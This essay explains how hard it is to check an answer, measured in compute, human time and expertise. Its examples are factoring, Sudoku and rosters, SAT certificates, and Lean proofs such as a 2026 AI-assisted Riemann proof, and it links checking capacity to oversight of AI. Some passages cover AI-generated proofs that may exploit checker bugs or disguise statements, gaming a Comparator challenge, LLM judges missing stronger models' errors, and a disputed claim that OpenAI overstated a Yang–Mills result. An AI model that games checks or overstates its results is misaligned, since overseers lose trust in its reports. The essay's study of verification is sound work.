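# When compute, human time and expertise disagree about how hard an answer is to check

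## What does it mean for an answer to be hard to check?

Generation is producing an answer. Checking, or verification, is deciding whether a given answer meets a stated requirement. One can be far harder than the other. This difference now matters in practice because AI systems produce proofs, programs and reports faster than anyone can read them, and oversight (people finding and correcting bad AI outputs or behaviour, directly or with tools) consists largely of checking. How much checking people can do depends on how hard it is, which can be measured in at least three ways: by the computing, the human time and the expertise it requires. These measures often differ on how hard the same answer is to check.

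### Factoring and the class NP

Factoring is the usual example of a problem whose answer is hard to find but easy to check. Multiplying two large primes is easy, but recovering them from their product is very hard by every publicly known method, and RSA encryption, which protects much internet traffic, relies on that difference. In September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number that he said divides RSA-260, a 260-digit challenge number that nobody had publicly factored. Anyone could confirm this with one division, which Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* described as child's play. Finding the number took about 4,900 GPU-days (a GPU is a graphics processor, the chip used for most heavy parallel computing), worth roughly $414,000, according to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému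 rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026). The record has since moved to RSA-896, which is about ten digits longer and took some 30 GPU-years to factor, according to Rzeczpospolita's *RSA-2048 złamane przez AI?* (2026).

The gap between the work of factoring a number and the work of checking the factors widens quickly as the number gets longer. In *cuda-mpqs*, Heinrichs and Januszewski (2026) factored a 100-digit number in 1 minute 25 seconds on a consumer graphics card and needed about 700 GPU-hours for 155 digits. From their 100-digit number to Lu's 260-digit one, GPU time increases about five-million-fold, though the methods and cards differ. The work of multiplying the factors back together increases only about sevenfold. Long multiplication of two n-digit numbers takes about n² single-digit products, or 2,500 for two 50-digit factors and 16,900 for two 130-digit factors.

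Computer scientists generalise the example with a class of problems called NP. A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if every "yes" has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. A certificate is extra material that makes the answer easier to check, and polynomial time means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Factoring fits if we rephrase it as "Does N have a factor greater than 1 and no greater than k?" Any factor in that range is a certificate, and one division checks it. The yes-or-no version is still enough to find the factors, because a person who could get such questions answered could halve the range each time and find the smaller factor of RSA-260 after about 430 questions.

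It is still unknown whether every question in NP is also quick to answer, which is the P versus NP problem. On 23 November 2026 the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proofs of its algebraic counterpart, VP ≠ VNP, but Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) points out that this does not settle the original problem. Nor has anyone proved that factoring is hard. How much easier checking is than finding depends on the methods known at the time, and those methods change. On 25 November Google published a paper, written by an AI system, with a proof that would improve on the guaranteed running time for factoring that had stood since 1992. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) notes that the proof still needed examining and that Google had yet to release the files for checking it by computer.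 The best practical methods already seemed to run at a comparable rate, so even a correct proof would not break any keys. Rumours of a polynomial-time method circulated the same week. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson passed them on in a blog comment of 24 November that he has since struck out. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) reports that by 28 November a related rumour, that an AI lab had broken 2,048-bit RSA, was spreading on social media. On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use, without naming the algorithms. A fast factoring method, if one appeared, would reduce the compute needed to find factors without changing the compute needed to check them.

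### Three measures

The definition of NP limits only the number of machine steps needed to check an answer, not the time or knowledge a person would need.

Compute is the machine time, operations or money needed to run a check. Human time is the minutes of attention that a person of a named kind needs to complete one. Both are quantities that we can add, average and budget. Expertise is the least training a person needs to do the check at the required error rate. Levels of expertise can at most be ranked. Long multiplication takes less training than graduate number theory, but it makes no sense to say that it takes a ninth as much. Some kinds of expertise can't even be ranked, because a cardiologist and a cryptographer can each do checks that the other cannot.

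A cruder substitute for the ordering is the number of people who qualify. When that number is small, money is a poor common unit for compute, human time and expertise. An employer can usually buy more GPU-hours or clerical work near the going rate. But if only thirty people in the world can do a check and all of them are busy, a higher offer moves one of them from another job without training anyone new.

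### Four things to settle first

None of these measures has a value until we specify the claim being checked, who or what checks it, what error rate is tolerable, and whether to count the resources used to build the checker.

The claim under check is the exact statement that the check is meant to settle. In Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green compares two attacks found with AI. One is a full attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and it runs in a few hours against a weakened version. Anyone can check the claim that the code recovers keys by running it. The other is a subtle speed-up of an attack on AES, a standard cipher, and claims of that kind can't be demonstrated so simply. A formal proof helps, because it is written in a language such as Lean that lets a program check every step, but a human expert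 often still has to confirm that the theorem, as worded, is the one that matters. The training needed to check an attack on a cipher or signature scheme therefore ranges from knowing how to run a program to being a cryptographer.

The checker may be a program, a person, or a person using a program, and any measure of how hard an answer is to check applies to only one of these. For example, "a human can check it in a minute" often means that a human with a computer can.

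A checker can err by passing a bad answer (false acceptance) or failing a good one (false rejection). Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 language models judge one another's answers on 12 benchmarks. As the models producing the answers got stronger, the judges caught a substantially smaller share of the wrong answers and accepted only a slightly larger share of the right ones. Newer models have long since overtaken all 15, but a false-acceptance rate still depends on the source of the answers as well as the checker. A rate measured on a weak model's mistakes may greatly understate how often the checker would pass a stronger model's mistakes.

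The last distinction is between setup effort, which goes into building a checker once, and per-answer effort, which goes into checking each answer with it. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Wei gives the examples of an answer key for a mathematics competition and test cases for a coding problem. Somebody prepares these in advance, and each later check becomes nearly trivial. With setup effort S, per-answer effort c and n answers, the average effort per answer is S/n + c. Suppose, for illustration, that an answer key takes ten hours to write and each exam then takes two minutes to mark. The average is 602 minutes if there is only one exam, but 2.6 minutes if there are a thousand.

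One person may do the setup work that makes an answer easier for others to check. In *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation*, Ma (2026) observes that every reader who wants to verify an ordinary scientific paper has to reconstruct its argument from the prose. Ma proposes that authors record the structure of claims and evidence once, for everyone. This would make a paper more work to produce but reduce the work that each reader now repeats.

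### The factors of a 1,000-digit number

Suppose someone offers two 500-digit numbers, p and q, as the prime factors of a 1,000-digit number N. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, by the applied mathematician Cook, uses a larger example with two 1,000-digit primes, and says that checking the factors takes a split second but finding them is practically impossible. In *New RSA number factored*, Cook estimates that factoring a 2,048-bit key, which has only 617 digits, would take about ten billion times the effort of factoring RSA-260.

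The checking times that follow are illustrative. They assume long multiplication as taught in school, a processor that does a billion multiplications of 64-bit blocks a second, and a careful person who works forty hours a week and takes two seconds for each single-digit multiplication and one second for each single-digit addition.

Each factor fills 26 blocks, so the processor does 26 × 26 = 676 block multiplications and finishes in under a millionth of a second. The person has to do 250,000 digit multiplications and about as many additions, which takes 750,000 seconds, or 208 hours, a little over five weeks of full-time work. The person needs only primary-school arithmetic. The check therefore takes almost no compute and little training, but a great deal of human time.

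Five weeks is also optimistic because people make errors. Someone who makes one error in every 10,000 steps will make about fifty in total, so their product will almost certainly not match N, and they will reject p and q even when both are correct. It is almost impossible for them to accept a wrong answer, since their errors would have to turn a wrong product into exactly the right thousand digits.

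A checker who can tolerate some false acceptance can use a much faster method, casting out nines. A number and the sum of its digits leave the same remainder on division by 9, so the checker adds up the digits of p, q and N, multiplies the remainders for p and q, and checks that the result leaves the same remainder as N. This takes about 2,000 additions, or 33 minutes, and at the same slip rate roughly four attempts in five contain no slip. A wrong product that is off by a random amount passes one time in nine. Two similar tests, which use 999 and 1,001 in place of 9 and add the digits in blocks of three, reduce that chance to about one in a million and together take just under two hours at five seconds a block.

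Those rates hold for honest mistakes, but someone who knows which tests the checker uses can choose false factors that pass all of them. The checker needs some number theory to see this and pick tests accordingly, so saving human time requires more expertise.

Multiplying p by q confirms that their product is N, but not that p and q are prime. One round of the standard probabilistic primality test takes about 1,660 squarings of a 500-digit number, each followed by a long division. A computer can do this in a few thousandths of a second, so both claims are trivial for it to check. At the speeds assumed above, a person could check the multiplication in a month, but would need more than 300 working years to run one round of the primality test on each factor.

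### The ratio of generating to checking

We can compare finding an answer with checking it by using the ratio r = resources to generate / resources to check, which has a separate value for each unit. For RSA-260, Lu's 4,900 GPU-days are about 420 million seconds. If we allow a generous thousandth of a second for the check and make the crude assumption that all processor-seconds are alike, r in compute is around 400 billion.

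Suppose the project took 500 hours of skilled work. A person who pastes the numbers into a program and reads the result spends a minute, so r for human time is 30,000. A person who multiplies two 130-digit factors with a pencil needs about 14 hours, so r is about 36. Expertise can be compared but not expressed as a ratio. The search required someone who could rework factoring software for GPUs with help from AI coding agents, while the check requires someone who can do long division.

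The values differ because people and machines divide the work of generating an answer differently from the work of checking it. If a computer does the multiplication, the human time for checking falls from 14 hours to a minute while the human time for generation stays the same, so r rises from 36 to 30,000 even though the answer and the claim haven't changed.

Wei's example of near-symmetry is the sum of two 900-digit numbers. At one second a column, the addition takes 15 minutes by hand. Checking it means doing it again, so r is 1, and it is about 1 on a computer too. Casting out nines doesn't help, since adding up all 2,700 digits would take 45 minutes and catch fewer errors. Yet a person can check the sum in 15 minutes, while checking the factors of a 1,000-digit number, where r is astronomical, would take them five weeks. A high r means that checking is faster than redoing the work, but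 it doesn't show whether a particular person has time for the check.

The ratio can also drop below 1. Wei's example is a new diet ("Eat only bison and broccoli"), which takes a moment to propose but years to test on a population.

### Why overseers of AI care which unit it is

Each part of overseeing AI systems uses a different resource. Training a model by rewarding its good answers takes an automatic check that can run on huge numbers of attempts, so what matters most there is how much compute the check uses and how often it accepts wrong answers. Wei's "verifier's law" ties what AI can learn to how checkable the task is. Reviewing finished outputs takes people's time. For science, Ma says that the effort of checking each paper, multiplied by the number of papers, has to stay within what the community of reviewers can supply. A team with 400 reviewer-hours a week that spends half an hour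 on each output can review 800 outputs a week, however many GPUs it owns. Staffing depends on expertise. If the same half-hour check requires a cryptographer and the team has only one, who works forty hours a week, the team can review only 80 outputs a week.

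## Why is a solved puzzle quick for a computer to check and slow for a person?

A Sudoku is a 9×9 grid with some digits printed in advance. The player fills in the rest so that every row, every column and every 3×3 box contains each digit from 1 to 9. Wei lists Sudoku among the tasks that take a long time to do but are trivial to check, without naming a unit of effort. Checking is trivial for a computer at any grid size, but whether it is trivial for a person depends on the grid.

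### Counting the readings

A 9×9 Sudoku grid has 27 groups (9 rows, 9 columns and 9 boxes) of 9 cells each, so checking every group takes 243 readings. A grid with s cells on a side has 3s groups of s cells, so it takes 3s² readings, or 30,000 when s is 100. If a person takes a second for each reading, the small grid takes about four minutes and the large one 8 hours 20 minutes, while a computer needs a fraction of a millisecond for either. Neither check takes any expertise beyond knowing the rules. The number of readings grows with s² for both the person and the computer, but the person is hundreds of millions of times slower at each one.

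People also make mistakes. If one reading in 1,000 goes wrong, the chance of at least one mistake on the small grid is 1 − 0.999²⁴³, or about 22%. On the large grid a person should expect about 30 mistakes, and the chance of making none is roughly one in ten trillion. Most are easy to fix, because misreading a digit usually makes a correct grid look as if it had a repeat, and rereading the group shows that it doesn't. Thirty such false alarms, at 100 seconds each, add 50 minutes to the large check. Overlooking a real repeat would be worse, but a single wrong digit in an otherwise correct grid causes a repeat in its row, column and box, so the person has three chances to notice it.

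### Timetables and rosters

Sudoku is a constraint satisfaction problem, meaning it has unknowns (the empty cells), values each unknown may take, and constraints that the values must meet together. Timetabling and staff rostering have the same form.

An invented hospital ward has 60 nurses, three shifts a day and a four-week roster. No nurse may work a late shift followed by an early one the next day, which gives 60 × 27 = 1,620 pairs of days to check. No nurse may work more than five days in a row, which gives 60 × 23 = 1,380 six-day stretches. Each of the 84 shifts needs enough nurses and at least one senior nurse, which adds 168 constraints. A computer can check all 3,168 constraints in less than a millisecond. A person who averages five seconds on each will take nearly four and a half hours and, if they make one mistake per 1,000 checks, has a 96% chance of making at least one.

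A checker's slips also do more harm here than in Sudoku, because a nurse's late shift followed by an early one breaks only one constraint, which the person looks at only once. But people seldom have to check a whole roster from scratch. After changing one nurse's shift on one day, they need to recheck about a dozen constraints, which takes a minute.

### Rules that start out in ordinary language

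The 3,168 constraints come from four rules, and a program can generate them once somebody has put the rules into code. A person can then check the four rules instead of the constraints, which takes minutes rather than hours. This requires more expertise, though, because the person has to be able to read the code and know the ward.

It is also easy to get wrong. The count above is incomplete because it covers only the six-day stretches that fall inside the four weeks. A nurse who worked the last five days of the previous roster could also work the first five days of this one, and a computer that correctly checks all 3,168 constraints would still accept the roster.

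Researchers now test how well language models do this kind of translation. According to *ConstraintBench* (2026), the usual benchmarks run the code a model writes and compare the result with a known answer. A match is weak evidence that the code includes every rule, because omitting a rule doesn't change the result if the best roster obeys it anyway. *ConstraintBench* instead asks models for the decisions themselves and checks each constraint separately. Some wishes have no formal counterpart. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) tested six language models on turning goals into a formal language for automated planning. When the given planning model could not express a goal, the correct response was to explain why.

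### From "this works" to "nothing works"

Checking becomes much harder when the claim is that no solution exists, or that none is better than the one given. Schur numbers show the difference. The Schur number S(k) is the largest n for which the whole numbers from 1 to n can be coloured with k colours so that no three numbers with a + b = c all share a colour (a and b may be equal).

Chen, Zhu and Long (2026), in *A new lower bound for the sixth Schur number*, printed a valid six-colouring of the numbers up to 537, one more than the record that had stood since 2000. To check it, a person has to add up about 13,000 pairs of same-coloured numbers and look up each sum to confirm that it has a different colour. At five seconds a pair, that takes 18 hours, though it requires no mathematics beyond addition. The colouring proves that the sixth Schur number is at least 537. Proving that it is exactly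 537 would require showing that no six-colouring of the numbers up to 538 is valid.

Failing to find a better answer doesn't prove that none exists. In the "weak" version of the problem, a and b must differ, and mathematicians had conjectured since the 1950s that five colours could reach 196 at most. In *FunSearch and Structured SAT Search for Weak Schur Partitions*, Vicenzi, Christofferson and colleagues (2026) reached 207, using structural clues from a partition of the same length that Fred Rowley had sent them. Checking their partition means testing 10,609 pairs. They had also used a language model to evolve the rule a simple program followed to place each number. That program stopped at 195 because its earlier placements, which it could not revise, had given each of the five colours two different numbers adding up to 196.

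Checking that a list of solutions is complete is just as hard. The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences gives 43 essentially different ways to attack every square of a 16×16 chessboard with as few queens as possible. Rostami and Bright found in 2025 that the right number is 371, and *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (Szeider, 2026) confirmed it. Any one placement is quick to check, but checking all 43 would not have revealed that others were missing.

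### How a certificate of impossibility works

Going through every case is feasible only for the smallest problems. UT Austin's *Schur Number Five*, a web page about the five-colour problem, puts the number of five-colourings of 1 to 161 at about 3.4 × 10¹¹². Going through them at 100,000 a second would take 10¹⁰⁰ years. A satisfiability (SAT) solver avoids most of this work by deducing facts that eliminate huge numbers of cases at once. It can also record those deductions as an unsatisfiability certificate, which a separate program then checks.

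Two colours, red and blue, and the numbers 1 to 5 are enough to show how this works. The solver receives the problem as clauses, each a list of alternatives, at least one of which must be true. For example, the sum 2 + 3 = 5 gives the clauses "2, 3 or 5 is red" and "2, 3 or 5 is blue". The six sums in this range give twelve clauses, and the certificate adds two lines.

1. **"1 is blue."** The checker assumes the opposite, that 1 is red, and follows what this forces. Since 1 + 1 = 2, 2 must be blue. Since 2 + 2 = 4, 4 must be red. Then 1 + 3 = 4 makes 3 blue and 1 + 4 = 5 makes 5 blue. Now 2, 3 and 5 are all blue, although 2 + 3 = 5. The assumption has failed, so the checker accepts the line.
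2. **The empty clause**, which has no alternatives and which no colouring can satisfy. The checker already has "1 is blue", and the same chain with the colours exchanged makes 2, 3 and 5 all red. It accepts this line too, and the proof is complete.

No line may eliminate the last remaining solution, so if the original problem had a solution, the enlarged list of clauses would still have one. A list that contains the empty clause has no solution, so if the enlarged list contains it, the original problem had none either. Certificates may also use symmetry. Red and blue are interchangeable here, so a solver could fix the colour of 1 at the start and skip half the cases. Five colours can be rearranged in 120 ways.

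Nobody has to trust the solver, because faulty reasoning produces a line that the checker rejects. Szeider deliberately corrupted both certificates and saved checker states, in thirteen ways, and the checker rejected every corrupted version.

Much of the computing goes into finding which earlier clauses justify a line. The DRAT format leaves that search to the checker, while the newer LRAT format gives the clauses in order as hints. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) credits this research with making LRAT checking faster than solving with CaDiCaL, a leading solver.

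### The largest certificates

In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) asked whether the whole numbers can be split into two parts so that neither contains a, b and c with a² + b² = c². This is possible for the numbers up to 7,824, and a computer can check such a split in a second. To prove that it is impossible for the numbers up to 7,825, the researchers divided the problem into a million cases and produced a certificate for each, plus one showing that the cases cover every possibility. The certificates filled almost 200 terabytes.

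*The Longest Proof in the History of Mathematics* (CNRS News, 2016) says that a person would need 10 billion years to read the 200-terabyte proof. That estimate looks far too high. At 20 characters a second without a break, reading it would take about 300,000 years, which is still far too long for a person to check it.

Part of the reason that no valid split reaches 7,825 fits on a page. In every valid split up to 7,824, the numbers 5,180 and 5,865 are in one part and 625 and 7,800 are in the other. Since 5,180² + 5,865² and 625² + 7,800² both equal 7,825², adding 7,825 to either part would complete a Pythagorean triple. A person can check those sums in a few minutes, but only the computation shows that every valid split divides the four numbers this way.

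*Schur Number Five* (Heule, 2017) proved that the fifth Schur number, S(5), is 160. Solving took just over 14 CPU-years (a CPU-year is one processor running for a year). Checking took about 36 CPU-years, of which 20.5 went to converting the certificates to the LRAT proof format and 15.6 to the final check. The ratio r of solving to checking compute is therefore about 0.4, compared with about 400 billion for RSA-260.

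More recent results include smaller problems. *The covering number C(12, 6, 4) is 41* (2026) makes a "none is better" claim that can be put as a lottery puzzle. With twelve numbers and six on each ticket, 41 tickets are enough for every set of four numbers to appear together on some ticket, and 40 are not. A person could check the 41 tickets by looking up all 495 sets of four, but ruling out 40 took certificates. *Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* (2026) settles one case of a conjecture by Chvátal about families of overlapping sets. Szeider's largest completed theorem is that 312 is the smallest n for which every red-blue colouring of 1 to n has 3 evenly spaced red numbers or 18 evenly spaced blue ones.

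| Result | Source | Solving, CPU-hours | Checking, CPU-hours | r | Certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythagorean triples | Heule and colleagues | 35,000 | 16,000 | 2.2 | almost 200 TB |
| Schur number five | Heule | 123,000 | 316,000 | 0.4 | 2.2 PB, compressed |
| Evenly spaced numbers, 312 | Szeider | 4,045 | 1,087 | 3.7 | 25.9 TB |
| Chvátal's conjecture, 8 elements | *Solution Space Partitioning for Extremal Set Theory* | 11.5 | 0.5 | 21 | 14 GB |
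| 41 tickets, one set of runs | *The covering number C(12, 6, 4) is 41* | 3.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 16 GiB |

The problems and machines differ too much for the ratios to show a clear trend. Some of the checks are also quick because the solver did extra work. Producing certificates for the Chvátal case, for example, increased the solving time from about 5 hours to 11.5.

Solvers that write the hints themselves avoid the conversion step that took up so much of the Schur check. In *Happy Ending*, Heule and Scheucher (2024) sent each certificate straight from the solver to a checker on another processor core. They proved that any 30 points in the plane, with no three on a line, include the corners of a convex hexagon with no other point inside. Solving and checking together took about 17,300 CPU-hours. Szeider solved the problem again and streamed 174 terabytes of certificates into Lean. On a sample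 of the runs, checking took about a quarter as long as solving.

Checkers can have bugs too, so researchers have built verified checkers, which come with a machine-checked proof that they accept only valid certificates. Verified checking used to take a lot of computing time. For *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking*, Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp (2016) spent 508 CPU-days regenerating the Pythagorean certificates, 871 adding hints and 2,608 running a verified checker. By 2026, verified checkers had almost no speed disadvantage. On one 276-megabyte certificate, the fastest verified checker that Szeider tried took 0.7 seconds of processor time on a binary version of the file, while an unverified one took 2.8 seconds on the text version.

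### What is left for the reader

A certificate is useful only to someone who can obtain it. Heule and colleagues published a 68-gigabyte file from which anyone could rebuild the full set in 13,000 CPU-hours, but Szeider found in August 2026 that the download link no longer worked. The project behind *Tournaments not inducible by five voters* (2026) checks each certificate, publishes a short digital fingerprint of it and then deletes the certificate. A sceptical reader therefore has to repeat the solving as well as the checking, which pushes r below 1.

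The reader also has to know that the clauses express the right problem, since a certificate can be valid even if they don't. The program that writes the Pythagorean clauses is 19 lines of C. The one for Schur number five is about a dozen lines, and Heule left it out of the machine-checked part because it was so simple. Researchers at the University of Southern Denmark later formalised the Pythagorean encoding in Coq, a proof assistant.

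Checking a filled grid, a roster or a Schur colouring takes little compute or expertise, but it takes a person a long time if the answer is large. Checking a claim that nothing works takes a lot of compute, and a lot of time for a person working unaided. A person who trusts the checker might need only an hour, most of it spent on those few lines of C, but has to be able to read them and understand why an empty clause proves that nothing works.

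Puzzles are a poor guide to tasks whose rules nobody has written down. Wei's first condition for a task that AI can easily learn is that everyone agrees on what a good solution is, and a Sudoku meets that condition from the start. If the nurses on the invented ward ask for a fair roster, they could mean equal numbers of weekends or equal numbers of nights, and a roster can satisfy one and fail the other. A computer can check either in under a millisecond, but the nurses have to choose between them, and they may not know which they meant until they see a roster they dislike.

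## What does a machine-checked proof leave for people to check?

A SAT certificate can prove that no colouring or roster exists, but most mathematics covers infinitely many cases and doesn't reduce to a finite list of clauses. Lean, the language into which Szeider streamed certificates, can express nearly all of it. People and AI systems write definitions, theorems and proofs in Lean, and a small program called the kernel accepts or rejects each proof. Checking that a theorem is true then takes little effort, far less than checking a proof written in ordinary prose. But no program can check whether anyone understands why the theorem holds.

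### Twelve referees and "99%"

Mathematicians normally check a proof by reading it. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no way of packing equal spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. The proof combined hundreds of pages of argument with extensive computer calculations, according to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*. The journal Annals of Mathematics gave it to twelve referees. After four years they said they were "99%" sure that it was correct but could not certify all of it, as Xataka recounts. Assuming each referee spent one eight-hour day a month on the proof, the review took about 4,600 hours of expert time.

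Hales decided to have a computer check the proof instead. He announced the project, Flyspeck, in January 2003 and finished it in August 2014. It took nearly three times as long as the referees had, because people had to spell out every step that a referee would have filled in or taken on trust. Those years went into producing the formal proof, and anyone who doubts it can now rerun the check without repeating that work.

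AI has since made formal proofs much faster to produce. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had a five-year project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. In Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*, Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, recalls that Buzzard laughed in April 2026 when people asked whether AI would help. Months later, an AI system formalised the theorem in 11 days.

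### How Lean checks a proof

Lean treats a statement as a type and a proof as a program that returns a value of that type. A type is a kind of value, such as "whole number" or "text". A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that takes any proof of A and returns a proof of B. Lean's kernel checks a proof by confirming that every function in it receives input of the right type and that the result has the type given by the theorem. A compiler does a similar check when it rejects code that multiplies a number by a word.

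People rarely write such a program out in full. To prove that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1, a user types the command "ring", and Lean works out which laws of arithmetic turn one side into the other. Commands like this are part of the elaborator, the large and extensible part of Lean that expands shorthand into a complete proof. The kernel checks only the complete proof, so nobody has to trust the elaborator or an AI system that uses it, just as nobody has to trust a SAT solver that supplies a certificate.

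A bug in the kernel, however, could let a false proof through. Lean has had bugs, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. Slides from Lean (2026) list the reference kernel in C++, nanoda and nanobruijn in Rust, and lean4lean in Lean itself. Anyone can write another and submit it to a public site. When two kernels disagree about a proof, at least one has a bug, and the disagreement shows programmers where to look.

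Separate kernels don't protect against a flaw in the logic they all implement. Two newer checkers, con-leche and con-ron, address this, each with a formal proof that it cannot accept an incorrect proof.

### 17.4 million lines in a day

The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859, is about where the zeta function equals zero. Some of these zeros, the "trivial" ones, are the negative even numbers. The hypothesis is that all the others lie on the line in the complex plane where the real part is 1/2. If it is true, mathematicians can estimate much more precisely how many primes there are below a given number.

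On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. He published a four-page note and a Lean library, but no paper. The library has 17.4 million lines in 175,187 files, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. On 21 November the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, the shared library of definitions and theorems on which the proof builds, certified that the statement and the proof were correct. Mint (2026) quotes their joint statement and reports that con-leche and con-ron were among the checkers they used.

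The checking took little computing compared with the SAT proofs. Nanoda needed 28 minutes on 80 threads (a thread is one stream of work on a processor), or about 37 thread-hours. At an illustrative price of five cents a thread-hour, that costs less than two dollars. This estimate excludes compiling the library into the complete proof that nanoda reads. ENTER.CO reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, repeated the compilation on an isolated machine and got an identical file of more than 61.5 billion bytes. The communities issued their certificate before all the checks had finished. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian news report, notes that on 22 November the official kernel was still checking the complete file, although it had already accepted every module separately.

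Reading the library at ten lines a minute would take a person 29,000 hours, or fourteen and a half years at 2,000 hours a year. That doesn't include the time needed to follow the argument. According to WIRED Japan's *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明。人間はその解読に苦闘している*, Alpöge later explained that he was joking when he said a version for human readers would take 250,000 pages. Mint repeated the figure as fact.

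At almost the same time, Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a rival 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Masullo, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford. Masullo claims to prove a more general version of the hypothesis. Superinteressante reports that he wrote the manuscript without AI and that the mathematician Brian Conrad spent months examining it. Many experts are still reserving judgement, partly because an earlier attempt by Masullo failed. The 17.4 million lines took a day to check, but months of a specialist's time have not settled whether the 940 pages are correct. The Lean community has begun to discuss how to formalise Masullo's manuscript too.

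### What the kernel cannot settle

On 12 November, eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Buzzard published four questions to ask about any proof described as verified in Lean. Xataka went through them for the Riemann proof.

| Question | What settled it | What a person needs to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the statement the right one? | Alpöge used the definition already in Mathlib | Number theory and the ability to read Lean |
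| Does the proof compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same file | The ability to run a build |
| Does it prove exactly that statement? | Comparator, a tool that compares statements | Care in setting up a trusted copy of the statement |
| Does it exploit a bug in Lean? | Every kernel accepted it, and it relies only on Lean's three standard axioms | Little training to run the kernels, but a lot to investigate a disagreement |

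Axioms are assumptions that Lean accepts without proof, and users can add their own, including false ones. Users can also type "sorry" in place of a missing proof. A single command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, and the list shows any use of "sorry". On 29 November the company Axiom Math announced a generalisation of the Riemann proof to a wider family of functions. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* reports that an independent check found exactly three extra axioms, all of which Axiom Math had declared. These axioms stand in for theorems from the literature, and somebody still has to confirm that they match those theorems.

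How much checking a proof needs also depends on who wrote it. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which may exploit bugs or change how Lean displays a statement. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. For an honest proof, the tick marks in the editor and the list of axioms are usually enough. For a malicious one, the manual recommends a tool called Comparator. A person writes the statement in a separate file, and Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox to keep any harmful code from reaching the rest of the computer. It then confirms that the proof's statement and every definition it uses match that file, and that the kernel accepts the proof. People can therefore use a proof from an AI system they don't trust, which is unusual among ways of overseeing AI.

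Lean's *Comparator* documentation uses the Riemann hypothesis to show what the tool can miss. Suppose a challenge leaves a blank for "true" or "false" and asks for a proof that the blank is equivalent to the hypothesis. A contestant can write "the Riemann hypothesis" in the blank and prove that it is equivalent to itself. The kernel accepts this proof because it is correct, even though it doesn't show whether the hypothesis is true. The documentation therefore requires a further check, possibly by a person, whenever a solution supplies its own definitions.

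### Reading one line

None of this helps if the person has written down the wrong statement. In Lean anyone can define an unrelated claim and name it TheRiemannHypothesis, or redefine the whole numbers so that a familiar-looking theorem means something else. According to the Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a Lean expert should confirm that the statement matches the mathematical claim when Mathlib doesn't already state the theorem. Mathlib's maintainers had already done this for the Riemann hypothesis, and Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* the year before the proof appeared, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit the proof.

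The statement fits on one line. It is that for every complex number s, if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. A number theorist recognises the negative even numbers as the trivial zeros. The exclusion of 1, where the zeta function has no value, looks odd to someone who doesn't know that every function in Lean has to return something for every input. Mathlib therefore assigns the zeta function a value at 1, and the exclusion stops that arbitrary value from affecting the hypothesis. A careful reader would also follow the definition of the zeta function down to more basic ones. If this takes four hours, that is about one seven-thousandth of the time needed to read the whole library, but it requires a person who knows both number theory and Lean.

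The reader can ignore nearly all the other definitions in the library. If Alpöge or Claude gave an intermediate object a misleading name, the proof would still establish the same theorem. *Why Lean?* (chihchengliang, 2026) cites an estimate from the Lean Atlas paper that 95% to 99% of proofs need no human review if one trusts Lean's checking and Mathlib. The share depends on how many new definitions a project introduces.

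Checking what a machine-checked proof establishes can take a lot of expertise, as a proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, shows. On 26 October OpenAI announced a proof that the pure version of the theory exists, and described this as part of one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, Peter Woit of Columbia University compares the Lean code, released later, with the official description of the problem. That description explicitly excludes a weak form of existence unless the proof also establishes further properties, and Woit argues that OpenAI proved the weak form. Running more kernels could not resolve this, because his objection could be right even if the proof has no errors, so someone who knows what mathematical physicists mean by "exists"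 has to judge it.

### When the claim is that the paper is right

OpenAI had announced a solution to another Millennium problem on 8 September. It proved that a solution of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down after a finite time ("blow-up"). Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that Lean played a major role both in this work and in a rival project by Tristan Buckmaster and Alpöge. OpenAI released an ordinary mathematical paper and hundreds of thousands of lines of Lean. Members of the Lean community ran the formal proof through checkers they had built, and it passed, according to de Moura.

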